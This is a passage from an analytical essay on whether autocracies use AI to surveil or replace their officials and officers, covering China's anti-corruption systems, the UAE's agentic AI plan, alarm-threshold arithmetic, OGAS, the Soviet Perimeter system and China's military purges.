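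The evidence suggests that digital repression doesn't reduce a ruler's need for soldiers and police, since people still have to make arrests. When digital repression rose, torture and political killings by the government tended to rise too. Frantz and colleagues think this is because better surveillance makes it easier to choose targets. In Egypt, the government used spyware to read dissidents' files and follow their movements, and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. But many of the practices in the digital repression index need no AI, and the data end in 2017, so today's systems might have a different effect.

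In a more recent example, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran's government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Millions of people still protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The cameras would have been little help to the regime if its forces had refused to shoot.

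It is also unclear whether digital repression keeps regimes in power. In comparisons across countries, a one-unit increase in digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse that was about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average risk of 3.7 percent. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with their own past, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Perhaps secure governments have more time and money to build systems for digital repression.

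The study provides little evidence on which kind of autocracy uses digital repression most. Its main analysis includes regime type only as a control variable in the estimates of collapse. The average scores for each regime allow a rough comparison. North Korea has the highest, followed by Turkmenistan, where one man holds power. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, are also near the top, along with Myanmar under its generals and China under its ruling party. Belarus, which Alexander Lukashenko ruled personally throughout the period, is near the bottom. These averages don't account for wealth or unrest, but they don't suggest that personalist rulers use digital repression more or less than other autocrats.

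A country's past may matter more than its regime type. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (Daminov 2025) compared 83 non-democratic regimes to find which combinations of conditions lead to heavy covert repression. One combination included widespread digital technology and a history of overt repression. Two others did not involve digital technology.

### Zero Trust

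China's best-known attempt to watch officials with AI is an anti-corruption system its researchers called Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. Chen (2019) reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (*South China Morning Post*) that the system could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' ties to family and friends. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a public contract in a relative's name, and alerted the authorities if the calculated chance of corruption passed a set level. The researchers said it could also use satellite images to check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

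From 2012, Zero Trust helped catch 8,721 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Chen does not report how many honest officials it flagged. Over roughly the same period, China disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees, so Zero Trust helped catch about 0.6 percent of them. It ran in 30 counties and cities, which cover about 1 percent of the country's area. These shares are too rough to show whether it caught more people than human inspectors would have.

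The system ran in relatively poor and isolated counties and cities, far from the centers of political power. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. The system was therefore used where officials could steal money meant for roads but were least able to threaten the country's leaders.

Even these officials resisted the system. Mayang and Li counties and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, switched it off. A party disciplinary official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi, said that nobody was willing to hand over the necessary data, though people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Others pointed out that no law or regulation authorized a computer to search sensitive databases. Zhang Yi, an anti-corruption official in Ningxiang, where the system was still running, said his agency was under enormous pressure.

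Local governments did not answer Chen's questions, so the explanation for the shutdowns comes from the researchers, who had some reason to blame the officials rather than the software. One researcher admitted that the software was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which would be a legitimate reason to switch it off but also a convenient excuse for anyone with something to hide.

The earlier rule for replacing people included the risk of provoking a coup, but the officials in Hunan and Jiangxi could resist much more safely by withholding data, raising legal objections and turning off the machine. A ruler who wants to automate his civil service will probably face this kind of resistance more often than rebellion, and it can defeat the plan just as thoroughly.

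### What Chinese officials built next

In 2019 the researchers saw little or no hope of extending Zero Trust to the whole country. China still has no single national system, but local authorities have since built much larger ones. Zhejiang province launched one in 2021. According to *用AI查贪官* ("Using AI to catch corrupt officials"), a commentary on a Chinese news site (马江博说趋势, 2026), it now connects 153 government systems and holds 6.4 billion records of how officials used their powers. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red warnings. Investigators confirmed 73 percent of them and recovered 1.4 billion yuan.

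Most of these systems do fairly simple work. One in Wuhan compared repair records, staff lists and official logs on housing maintenance. A construction company with only a few employees and no building crew had taken on repairs at 116 residential estates in five years. Within a month, investigators opened cases against nine public employees. Inspectors in Zhejiang turned the methods used in more than 1,000 past cases into about 300 rules, and software checks new records against them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly help with guidance and paperwork.

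In all these systems, the software supplies leads and people decide what to do with them. In one Zhejiang case, AI found suspicious scores in the bidding for a public lighting project. Investigators then checked the evidence and detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* quotes a local anti-graft official as saying there were too many tenders for people to look at every project. On this account, AI makes up for a shortage of inspectors without replacing them or the officials they inspect.

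Language models have taken on more of the work in a few places. In Hefei, a model reviewed a tender for elevators in 15 minutes, which would normally take five experts three and a half hours, according to People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026). The human panel then examined the findings and approved them unanimously. Police forces are exploring models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. These uses are advisory or clerical.

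A system in Chongqing comes closer to checking political reliability. It monitors the "political ecology" of 255 party committees in government departments, districts, state companies and universities, according to *科技赋能政治监督* ("Technology empowers political supervision", 2026), an article on the Communist Party's news site, 中国共产党新闻网. Twenty-seven agencies, including the party's personnel department and the auditors, supply data. The criteria include political leadership and "ideological guidance" as well as the use of power. The system has issued 323 warning notices, and the city's discipline inspectors have pressed the committees to correct 3,018 problems.

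The city's party committee oversees this work and its discipline commission runs it, so the system strengthens one part of the party against others. In *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, a translation with commentary, Cowhig (2026) writes more generally that automated auditing may favor centralization, but that the results depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. If Xi's own office set the criteria and received the warnings before the commission did, the same software would serve personal rule.

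Little evidence so far suggests that fear of a coup drives these projects. The cases that Chinese media publicize are against village officials and procurement managers. The purges of senior officers appear to be separate from this use of AI. A 2025 commentary by Stefanie Kam for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, discusses both the fall of two former defense ministers and the use of DeepSeek in welfare-fraud and bribery cases, but does not suggest that AI exposed the ministers. By 2019, Guizhou province had a cloud system that tracked every policeman's movements, which is a closer parallel to monitoring armed men. Such a system could help a leader who fears a coup notice a police unit in the wrong place, but it would also be useful for routine dispatching.

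### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

The most ambitious plan to delegate government work comes from the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy and therefore outside the three-way comparison. In April 2026 it announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The Dubai Media Office's announcement includes the phrase "autonomous execution and decision-making", which would be at least delegation.

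By the end of November, the government had approved a strategy and started to prepare its staff:

| Month in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | The prime minister announces the target |
| August | More than 100 federal officials attend a workshop to launch the strategic part of the project |
| October | Dubai starts a program to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies |
| November | The cabinet approves the strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for building and running agents |
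| November | Seventeen companies and other partners join the platform |
| November | Nine technology companies agree to help train more than 80,000 government employees |

The August workshop marked the operational start of the project, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. The National reported the October program in *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). All six steps are announcements or preparations, so they don't establish that agents have taken over any official's job. Huda Al Hashimi, one of the officials involved, summed up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables", and a government that retrains 80,000 employees presumably means to keep many of them.

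Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether the government has met its target. The April announcement refers to half of "sectors and services", ANI to half of "operations, services, and tasks", and *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) to half of sectors, services and processes. An agent that renews parking permits could count as one of the services in that half, even if every senior official still did the same work.

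The plan also seems to leave the most dangerous insiders in place. In a monarchy, the ruler's relatives are better placed than clerks to remove him, and members of the ruling families hold many of the highest offices. The crown prince of Dubai is the defense minister, and he attended a review of the project, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The plan is more likely motivated by faster and cheaper services than by fear of insiders.

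The Emirates' suppliers could still become a danger. FedAI's partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. But the agents are supposed to run inside secure government infrastructure, which would limit what the companies could see or change.

### Does the type of regime matter?

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) expected the features that make AI useful for authoritarian practices to vary significantly between democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes. They examined six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American license-plate readers and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For each system, they traced ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to oversight and current use.

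They found the same kinds of features under both democratic and autocratic governments, though in different combinations. Governments gathered administrative data and passed it to the police. Rules had gaps and failed to deter misuse, and users ignored procedures meant to keep people in control. Systems run by a central executive, particularly in the army and security services, often escaped formal oversight. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

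If the same weaknesses turn up in Amsterdam and Moscow, the details of a contract or an audit may be more informative than regime type in predicting how a government uses AI. The finding about users also casts some doubt on the Chinese assurances that people make the final decision, since a tired inspector who approves every warning leaves the decisions to the software, even though he keeps his job.

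The study is weaker evidence against differences among autocracies. It includes only two of them, one party-based and one personalist, and no junta. Sania and colleagues also chose systems with enough public documentation in English, which probably excluded the most secretive ones. And the study covers how AI enables authoritarian practices in general, not why a ruler would want to replace his own officers. Two governments could buy the same software for different reasons, such as catching burglars or watching generals.

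### Where to set the alarm

Anastasopoulos and Lian raise a different problem, which any ruler would face. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious a person must look before it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents, but it also catches more innocent people and so angers more of the population. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that rulers tend to swing between catching too many innocent people and missing too many threats.

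The arithmetic is worst when real threats are rare. Let π be the share of people who are a threat, *s* the share of threats that the system catches, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, one citizen in ten thousand is a threat and the system is 99 percent accurate. If that means it flags 99 percent of threats and 1 percent of everyone else, only about 1 percent of the people it flags are threats.

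Their claim that no amount of computing power can change this is too strong. If a better system flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, about 91 percent of the people it flagged would be real threats. But they also argue that people learn to avoid whatever the system looks for and that officials feed it the numbers their superiors want, and both problems would remain. Tools meant to give the center more control can also help local officials cover up problems. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest.

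Anastasopoulos and Lian are mainly concerned with screening millions of citizens. They accept that AI is better at recognizing known people in controlled settings. A ruler's generals are few and well known to him, and he can order them to carry a monitored phone. In these respects elites are an easier target than the public, but each mistake is far more damaging. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 of an army's 20,000 officers are plotting.

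| Setting | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Loyal officers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (s = 0.95, f = 0.02) | 19 | 1 | 400 |
| High threshold (s = 0.60, f = 0.001) | 12 | 8 | 20 |

With the low threshold, the ruler catches nearly all the plotters but also accuses 400 loyal officers, who are armed and now have a grievance. With the high threshold, he leaves eight plotters in place, which may be enough for a coup if they command the right units.

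Zhejiang's system does much better, with 73 percent of its red warnings confirmed, because its task is easier. Corruption is fairly common, and someone who draws a public salary and unemployment benefit at the same time leaves a record of both, whereas a general who is thinking about betrayal may leave no record. Success against corruption is therefore weak evidence that AI can find disloyal officers.

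The three types of regime would probably make different mistakes. No one can stop a personalist ruler from choosing the low threshold and dismissing all 419 suspects, so he is the most likely to turn loyal officers into enemies. In a junta, the accused have friends in government who would press for the high threshold. A ruling party can send each warning to its own inspectors first, as Chinese officials do. This protects more innocent people, but it takes time and needs many reliable inspectors, so the party saves less labor.

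### Wanting to replace officials and being able to

Governments can import surveillance technology. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that Huawei had installed it in more than a dozen authoritarian countries by 2019, and that Israeli companies had sold spying software to governments as different as Angola, Bahrain and Nicaragua. Even governments with little technical skill can shut down the internet, and Eritrea and Tajikistan have more digital repression than their capacity would suggest. Across all the countries in the study, digital repression was almost uncorrelated with income per person.

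Replacing officials is harder, because someone or something must still do their work. Zero Trust needed access to 150 databases, and party inspectors spent many hours labeling suspicious entries by hand to train it. A machine has much less usable data if land records are on paper or ministries invent their figures. The evidence that personalist regimes are worse off in this respect is indirect. Their economies grow more slowly than those of other autocracies, and their weak institutions have hampered their armies and weapons programs. Rich monarchies can hire foreign companies to build the systems, and a party-based state like China has large administrative archives and companies that can build them.

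A government can't replace more official posts with AI than its ruler wants to or than the state is able to, so the share it replaces should be close to the smaller of those two limits. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of posts. In the last column, every government can buy systems good enough to replace 25 percent.

| Government | Ruler wants to replace | State can replace | Replaced now | Replaced once systems are easy to buy |
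|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor personalist regime | 30% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Rich monarchy | 15% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Party-based regime | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Junta | 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

At first the personalist regime is tied for last in the number of posts replaced, although its ruler wants replacement most. An observer who looked only at that number would conclude that he had no special motive. Once the systems are easy to buy, the regime moves into first place, even though his motive hasn't changed. The 2026 record resembles the earlier stage, with the most visible programs in a rich monarchy and a large party-based state. That record is consistent with a strong personalist motive but isn't evidence for one.

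The gap in capacity may close quickly. Agents that can read scanned documents and reconcile inconsistent records would reduce the need for tidy databases, and suppliers may offer packaged software for whole ministries. A lack of skilled administrators would then hold the ruler back less than it does now, though he would still lose patronage by cutting jobs, and his officials could still withhold data, as officials did in Xiushui.

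Personalist rulers with oil money are the best test available today because they can already afford AI that poorer ones can't. If they replace officials sooner than equally rich governments of other kinds, and start with the tax police or the presidential office rather than the office that issues parking permits, fear of insiders would be a plausible reason. If they buy the same AI service agents as other governments and keep their officials, that fear is probably a weaker motive than the theory predicts.

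## Whether collective leadership slows delegation

A politburo or junta can slow a leader who wants to hand decisions to machines, but only while its members could remove him for ignoring them. Even then, their objections may have little to do with safety. In 1970 the Soviet leadership declined to fund a national computer network largely because two agencies were fighting over who would run it. But in the 1980s a Soviet marshal apparently rejected an automatic nuclear trigger because he thought it too risky.

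### Why council members might object

The most obvious way collective leadership could slow delegation is through a veto, which is stronger when fewer members are needed to block a decision. If each member of a seven-person council had an independent 30 percent chance of opposing a given machine, the council would block it 92 percent of the time if one objection were enough, but 13 percent of the time if four were needed. Real members read the same briefings and influence one another, which would bring the two figures closer together. Both could fall to almost zero if all the members wait to learn what the leader wants before they speak.

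Members may also learn things the leader would rather hide. If an autonomous weapon fails its trials, the defense minister probably has the report and can bring it to the next meeting. This works only for projects that pass through a ministry run by another member, because a leader who buys software through his private office can keep his colleagues from learning that it exists.

Rivalry among leaders can stop a project that they all think would work. A program that reads officials' messages would give whoever controls it a file on every member of the ruling council, so each member has reason to refuse it until he is sure that no rival will run it. Some might settle for the right to inspect it, and their distrust of one another would then lead them to inspect it seriously.

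Members of a collective leadership also protect the staff who give them influence. An interior minister with 200,000 police would lose influence if software let the state manage with 50,000, even if the software worked well. He might welcome the same software as a replacement for the defense minister's soldiers. How strongly members resist therefore depends on whose staff would be replaced, and a leader can weaken the resistance by starting with a ministry whose head has no allies.

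### When the leader has to listen

In Svolik's theory of power-sharing, a dictator and his allies agree to divide power, but no court can enforce the agreement and each side hides things from the other. The dictator can add to his own power a little at a time while his allies see only hints of it. If they wait too long to rebel, he will be too strong for them, but if they rebel because of a false rumor, they destroy an arrangement that suited them.

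Boix and Svolik (2013) argued in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help with both problems. Regular meetings let the allies see more of what the leader is doing and let him show that he is keeping his side of the bargain. He benefits too, because allies who feel safe have less reason to plot.

The arrangement holds only if the allies could rebel with a fair chance of winning. Boix and Svolik (2009) called this a "crude but credible threat" in an earlier draft. Once the leader becomes much stronger than his allies, the council breaks down or keeps meeting without restraining him.

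AI could weaken a council in two ways. A system that only the leader's staff can inspect brings back the secrecy that council meetings had reduced. And if machines replace soldiers whom the leader's allies could have called on, a rebellion by those allies is less likely to succeed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without a confrontation. A general on the council values his present share of power at 2. A successful rebellion would bring him 4 and a failed one nothing. At first a rebellion has a 40 percent chance of success, so it is worth 1.6 to him and he stays loyal. The leader knows that the general would rebel if his share fell below 1.6. The leader then replaces the palace guard with machines in four steps, each lowering the chance of a successful rebellion by 5 percentage points. After the fourth step a rebellion is worth 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, and the leader can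 cut the general's share to just above that.

The general never had a reason to act if he looked only at his current share. Had he looked ahead, he would have compared the 1.6 he could get by rebelling at the start with the 0.8 he would end up with, and demanded a say over the machines while his threat to rebel still mattered. A council is therefore better able to slow the deployment of the first autonomous guard unit than the fifth.

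Some leaders would prefer not to share power at all. Paine, who models deals between dictators and their rivals, points out that sharing power also strengthens the rivals, so it does not clearly solve the problem of broken promises. A general with a real command can use it to demand more or to take over. Machines might let a leader avoid this risk by handing out council seats and titles while keeping the armed units under his own control.

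An organization chart doesn't show an outsider whether a council restrains anyone. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) found that 68 percent of autocracies had a ruling party both during the Cold War and after it. Tanzania and Guinea had similar-looking parties and legislatures, but Guinea's did not restrain President Sékou Touré, whose opinions became law as he spoke them. Magaloni argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that what matters is whether the party really controls who gets political posts and whether people expect it to last. A member can oppose the leader and hope to keep his seat only if he owes it to the party rather than to the leader.

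### What research on war can tell us

The best statistical evidence on whether insiders restrain autocrats comes from foreign policy. Weeks (2012) argued in *Strongmen and Straw Men* that civilian officials in a party regime and officers in a junta can both hold the leader to account for a foolish war, but that the civilians tend to be more skeptical of force. A personalist ruler faces no group that can effectively do this, and the men who become personalist rulers tend to be unusually willing to fight.

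To test this, Weeks used new measures of regime type and checked whether, in ordered pairs of countries in each year from 1946 to 1999, the first country started a militarized dispute with the second. A world of 100 countries has 9,900 such pairs a year, nearly all of them peaceful. By working with pairs, Weeks could adjust for factors such as a shared border or a lopsided balance of power, so that a government doesn't look aggressive merely because it has dangerous neighbors.

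Civilian regimes whose elites could restrain the leader were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, while juntas and personalist regimes were more likely to. In an earlier article, Weeks had found that democracies seemed to make more believable threats than autocracies only because researchers had treated all autocracies alike. Foreign governments have reason to believe a leader's threats when insiders can visibly punish him for backing down.

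The result for juntas is less certain than the one for party regimes, because armies are more likely to take power in countries that face territorial threats, and those countries fight more regardless of who governs them. When researchers control for these threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear, and in some estimates civilian dictatorships are more warlike than military ones.

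These findings don't apply directly to technology. The whole politburo knows when a leader has sent troops across a border, and usually knows within months whether it went badly, but it might not know that he has given a program the power to dismiss officers. Even if it did know, the program might run for years before anything went obviously wrong, and by then the politburo might be unable to punish him.

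Weeks's results are therefore most useful for large, visible projects, such as an autonomous branch of the armed forces or a change in who can launch nuclear weapons, and least useful for software that a leader can install quietly and extend with an update. They also concern decisions to use force, on which cautious and self-interested officials would often give the same advice. An official whose staff would keep their jobs under automation may have no selfish reason to be cautious about it.

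### OGAS and the fight over who would run it

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a network to help run the planned economy, called OGAS, the Russian abbreviation for National Automated System for Computation and Information Processing. According to Longterm Wiki, its three tiers were to be a main computer center in Moscow, up to 200 centers in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at important workplaces, all communicating over telephone lines. Officials could have followed production as it happened instead of waiting for reports to pass up through the ministries. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments.

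The authorities had already rejected a similar plan in 1959, Anatoly Kitov's design for a national network, because the military did not want to share information with civilian planners.

Glushkov presented his own plan to the Politburo on October 1, 1970. General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev and Premier Alexei Kosygin had promised to back it, according to New East Digital Archive, but neither came to the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something much smaller. He praised computers he had seen in Minsk that controlled lights and music in hen houses to make the hens lay more eggs.

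The Politburo left Glushkov's proposal for a national computer network "neither fully rejected nor approved", as the historian Benjamin Peters put it in *How Not to Network a Nation*, so Glushkov did not get the money to build it. The following year's party congress endorsed only more local computer systems.

There were good reasons to hesitate. The network would have been enormously expensive, and factory managers who already sent Moscow false figures on paper could have done the same over the network. Another review of Peters's book, Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, notes that local centers got some immediate benefit from computer models that supported their decisions, so the more modest course was defensible.

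Garbuzov's main concern seems to have been control. The Central Statistical Administration was to run OGAS, which would have let a competing agency see into state finances and receive a large share of the money. Peters reports a rumor that Garbuzov privately warned Kosygin before the meeting that the finance ministry would sabotage any reforms resulting from the project if the Central Statistical Administration stayed in charge. Even without the rumor, Garbuzov's hen-house example is hard to read as a technical assessment of a national network. Self-interest was the main obstacle in 1970, as it had been in 1959, when the military was protecting its information.

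Glushkov was stopped without a formal veto because his patrons stayed away, a determined minister spoke against him, and the others could postpone a decision without openly refusing. Peters thinks the Soviet administration was too flexible rather than too rigid, because agencies that were supposed to cooperate could act independently. The result might have been different if Brezhnev had come and insisted, so the case also shows that a council's power to slow a project can depend heavily on the leader not caring much about it.

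Soviet ministries kept using computers after 1970, but they built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. The Politburo had slowed computerized central control of the economy much more than it had slowed automation. A modern council might likewise reject a single AI system that could watch every ministry, while each member bought a separate system for his own staff. Local officials in China who switched off Zero Trust were also protecting their own authority, though they ranked much lower.

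### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

From Brezhnev's time on, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, as the journalist David Hoffman recounts in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, was meant to make retaliation possible even then. Drawing on Hoffman's research, The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* describes how it would start and finish. The usual account of the whole sequence is as follows:

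1. Leaders who fear an attack switch the system on. The rest of the time it can't launch anything.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks its communication links with the military command. If they work, the commanders are presumably alive and the decision stays with them.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
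5. If those officers decide to go ahead, they launch special command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets cross the country, they send the launch order to whatever missiles have survived.

A fully automatic version would have left out the officers. Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missiles and related systems, said in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger for this version. According to the interview record in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), the sensors would launch the command rockets by themselves if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

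Surikov said he briefed the head of his institute, Iurii Mozzhorin, and then Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry. Both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. According to Surikov, nobody ever built the trigger.

The testimony is first-hand, but it has weaknesses. Hines prepared the record from notes, and Surikov was describing events from several years earlier. Baklanov became a Central Committee secretary only in 1988, so either he saw the design well after Perimeter was in service or Surikov gave him a title he acquired later. Another former official, Vitalii Kataev, described the automatic trigger in terms that suggest a working device. But Daily Kos (2009) quotes a talk, apparently by Hoffman, in which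 the speaker says the Soviets drew up plans for full automation, decided it was too risky to trust computers with the decision, and kept the men in the bunker as a "human firewall". The officers probably remained part of the system.

If Surikov was right, Baklanov, a party official, approved the automatic trigger, and Akhromeev, a professional soldier, stopped it. Surikov's account contains no sign that the Politburo discussed it. Baklanov was responsible for the industry that would have built the device, which may have made him a poor judge of whether it should exist. Akhromeev had a trusted adviser from outside the design team and enough authority to refuse.

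Scrutiny is a better explanation than self-interest. Self-interest could have played a part, since an automatic trigger would have taken a decision away from officers and given it to equipment that a missile institute had designed. But keeping a handful of men in a bunker did little for Akhromeev's budget or his following. One would also expect scrutiny from a soldier who knew how often sensors fail.

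People in the Soviet system could hesitate. During an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general recalls in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) that when the time came to press a button, Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Officers in the bunker might have hesitated too.

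### When the whole council wants the machine

Perimeter is also an example of a ruling group accepting a good deal of automation. A surprise attack on Moscow would have killed every member of the group, so none of them gained by leaving the country unable to retaliate. Johnson and Horowitz's arguments about fear of officers and fear of a first strike both concern what a government wants. A council is much more likely to agree to automate out of fear of a first strike, because an outside enemy threatens every member, while a plan to replace officers threatens some and helps others.

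Two Soviet veterans of the project, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, gave a further reason in interviews with *Wired*, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, and Zheleznyakov spoke of cooling down "hotheads". If retaliation was certain, nobody in Moscow had to rush to launch on an unconfirmed warning. This may be a flattering explanation after the fact, but the logic is sound, and it would appeal to council members who worried about what a frightened colleague might do.

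Members of a collective leadership may accept a program making decisions if they see it as neutral. If two factions can't agree on who should run the personnel department, because the winner would promote his own people, they might agree on a program with fixed criteria, provided each believed the other could not change it. They would then look closely at who holds the passwords, but might never ask whether the program's appointments are sensible or fair to ordinary officials. The faction that understood software better might also get the criteria it wanted while the other thought it had won a compromise.

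Councils can also exclude outside criticism. The Soviet leadership kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War, although a retaliation system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The speaker quoted by Daily Kos calls this secrecy a dangerous mistake. A strategist from outside the inner circle could have quickly pointed out the problem. A politburo can examine a system independently of its leader and still miss such a flaw because all its members share a blind spot.

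The members of a junta can restrain their leader, and would probably object to an autonomous force that answered only to him, as they would to a private army. But if Weeks is right that officers are less skeptical of force, they may be much readier to approve autonomous weapons for use against rebels or a neighboring country. They would argue over whose command got the drones, and an analyst could easily mistake that argument for caution about the weapons.

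### China's military commission loses its members

China has two bodies that could in principle restrain Xi Jinping on these questions. One is the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, which has had seven members since the party congress of October 2022: Xi, Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. Several of the others worked under Xi earlier in their careers, so they owe him more than he owes them. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), mentioned no change to the Standing Committee at the Central Committee's plenary meeting in October 2026.

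The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, also started with seven members in 2022 but had two by the end of November 2026.

| Member in 2022 | Main responsibility | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
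| Li Shangfu | Defense minister from 2023 | Lost his ministry in 2023; the party expelled him in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Joint staff | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Political work | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Discipline inspection | Became vice chairman in 2025 and joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

The last two removals show how a collective procedure can continue after it has stopped restraining anyone. On August 28, 2026, China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state's version of the commission, which left two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On September 21 the Politburo considered and approved the commission's reports on the two men, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). So one collective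 body reviewed the findings of another, but the only active members of the commission that submitted them were Xi and Zhang Shengmin.

Mark Antonio Wright (2026) notes in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* that Zhang Shengmin is a former political commissar who led the purges. His power comes from investigating officers on Xi's behalf rather than from troops who would follow him. Zhang Youxia, by contrast, had fought in the war with Vietnam and had standing in the army that did not depend entirely on Xi. In Boix and Svolik's terms, removing him mattered because he was one of the few people whose threat to rebel might have been credible.

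The purge goes well beyond the commission. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) calls it the country's biggest military purge in half a century. Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 party expulsions on October 29, the last day of the plenum. In *The Fifth Plenum*, published in a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty, Hu (2026) writes that purges have emptied a quarter of Central Committee seats.

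That estimate is about right as a count of absences. The committee began in 2022 with 205 full members and 171 alternates, and 162 members and 117 alternates attended the plenum, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Attendance was 97 people, or 26 percent, below the original 376. Some of the missing may have died or been ill, so the share purged is probably somewhat lower.

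Those who attended "unanimously agreed" that the Politburo had made progress in a long list of areas. Leninist parties normally show unanimity in public, even when their leaders are fighting bitterly in private, so this is weak evidence of what anyone said behind closed doors. The expulsion of members who had their own power bases is better evidence. Egorov and Sonin (2024) concluded, even before most of these expulsions, that the Chinese government had eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

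China's constitution gives the commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work, so Xi could overrule the other six members even when every seat was full. Their influence came from what they knew and who would follow them. In 2022, a plan to put autonomous units under Xi's direct command would have come before six generals, including one who ran the joint staff and another who had managed weapons procurement. It would now come before one general, who specializes in discipline. He might have trouble getting the kind of independent advice that Korobushin gave Akhromeev. Officers hold many senior posts on an acting or unconfirmed basis, according to observers quoted in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), and they have good reason to avoid annoying Xi, whose confirmation they need.

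None of this shows that the commission objected to military AI, or that Xi removed anyone for doing so. The official charges concern violations of discipline and law. The purges might delay automation for a while, since testing new weapons requires experienced officers and buying them requires procurement staff who aren't afraid to sign contracts. A leader also has less reason to purge generals who can't obstruct him, so the purges might mean that Xi had felt constrained until recently.

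China's remaining checks on delegation are mostly below the top leadership, in ministries and provinces that can withhold data or let a project stall, as Soviet ministries did with OGAS. These checks work best against systems that need many agencies to cooperate, and would do little to stop a system that Xi's own office or the two-man commission could buy, run and keep secret.

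## Assessing four governments step by step

Vladimir Putin probably has more reason to replace insiders with machines than the rulers of China, Myanmar or the United Arab Emirates, but China is better able to do it. This ranking comes from a scoring procedure with five steps:

1. Classify the regime as it is now, and find out who could remove the leader.
2. Rate how much the leader fears insiders.
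3. Rate what replacing them would cost him in lost patronage and in the risk of provoking a coup.
4. Rate the state's capacity to build or buy AI that could do their work.
5. Rate independent scrutiny of the change.

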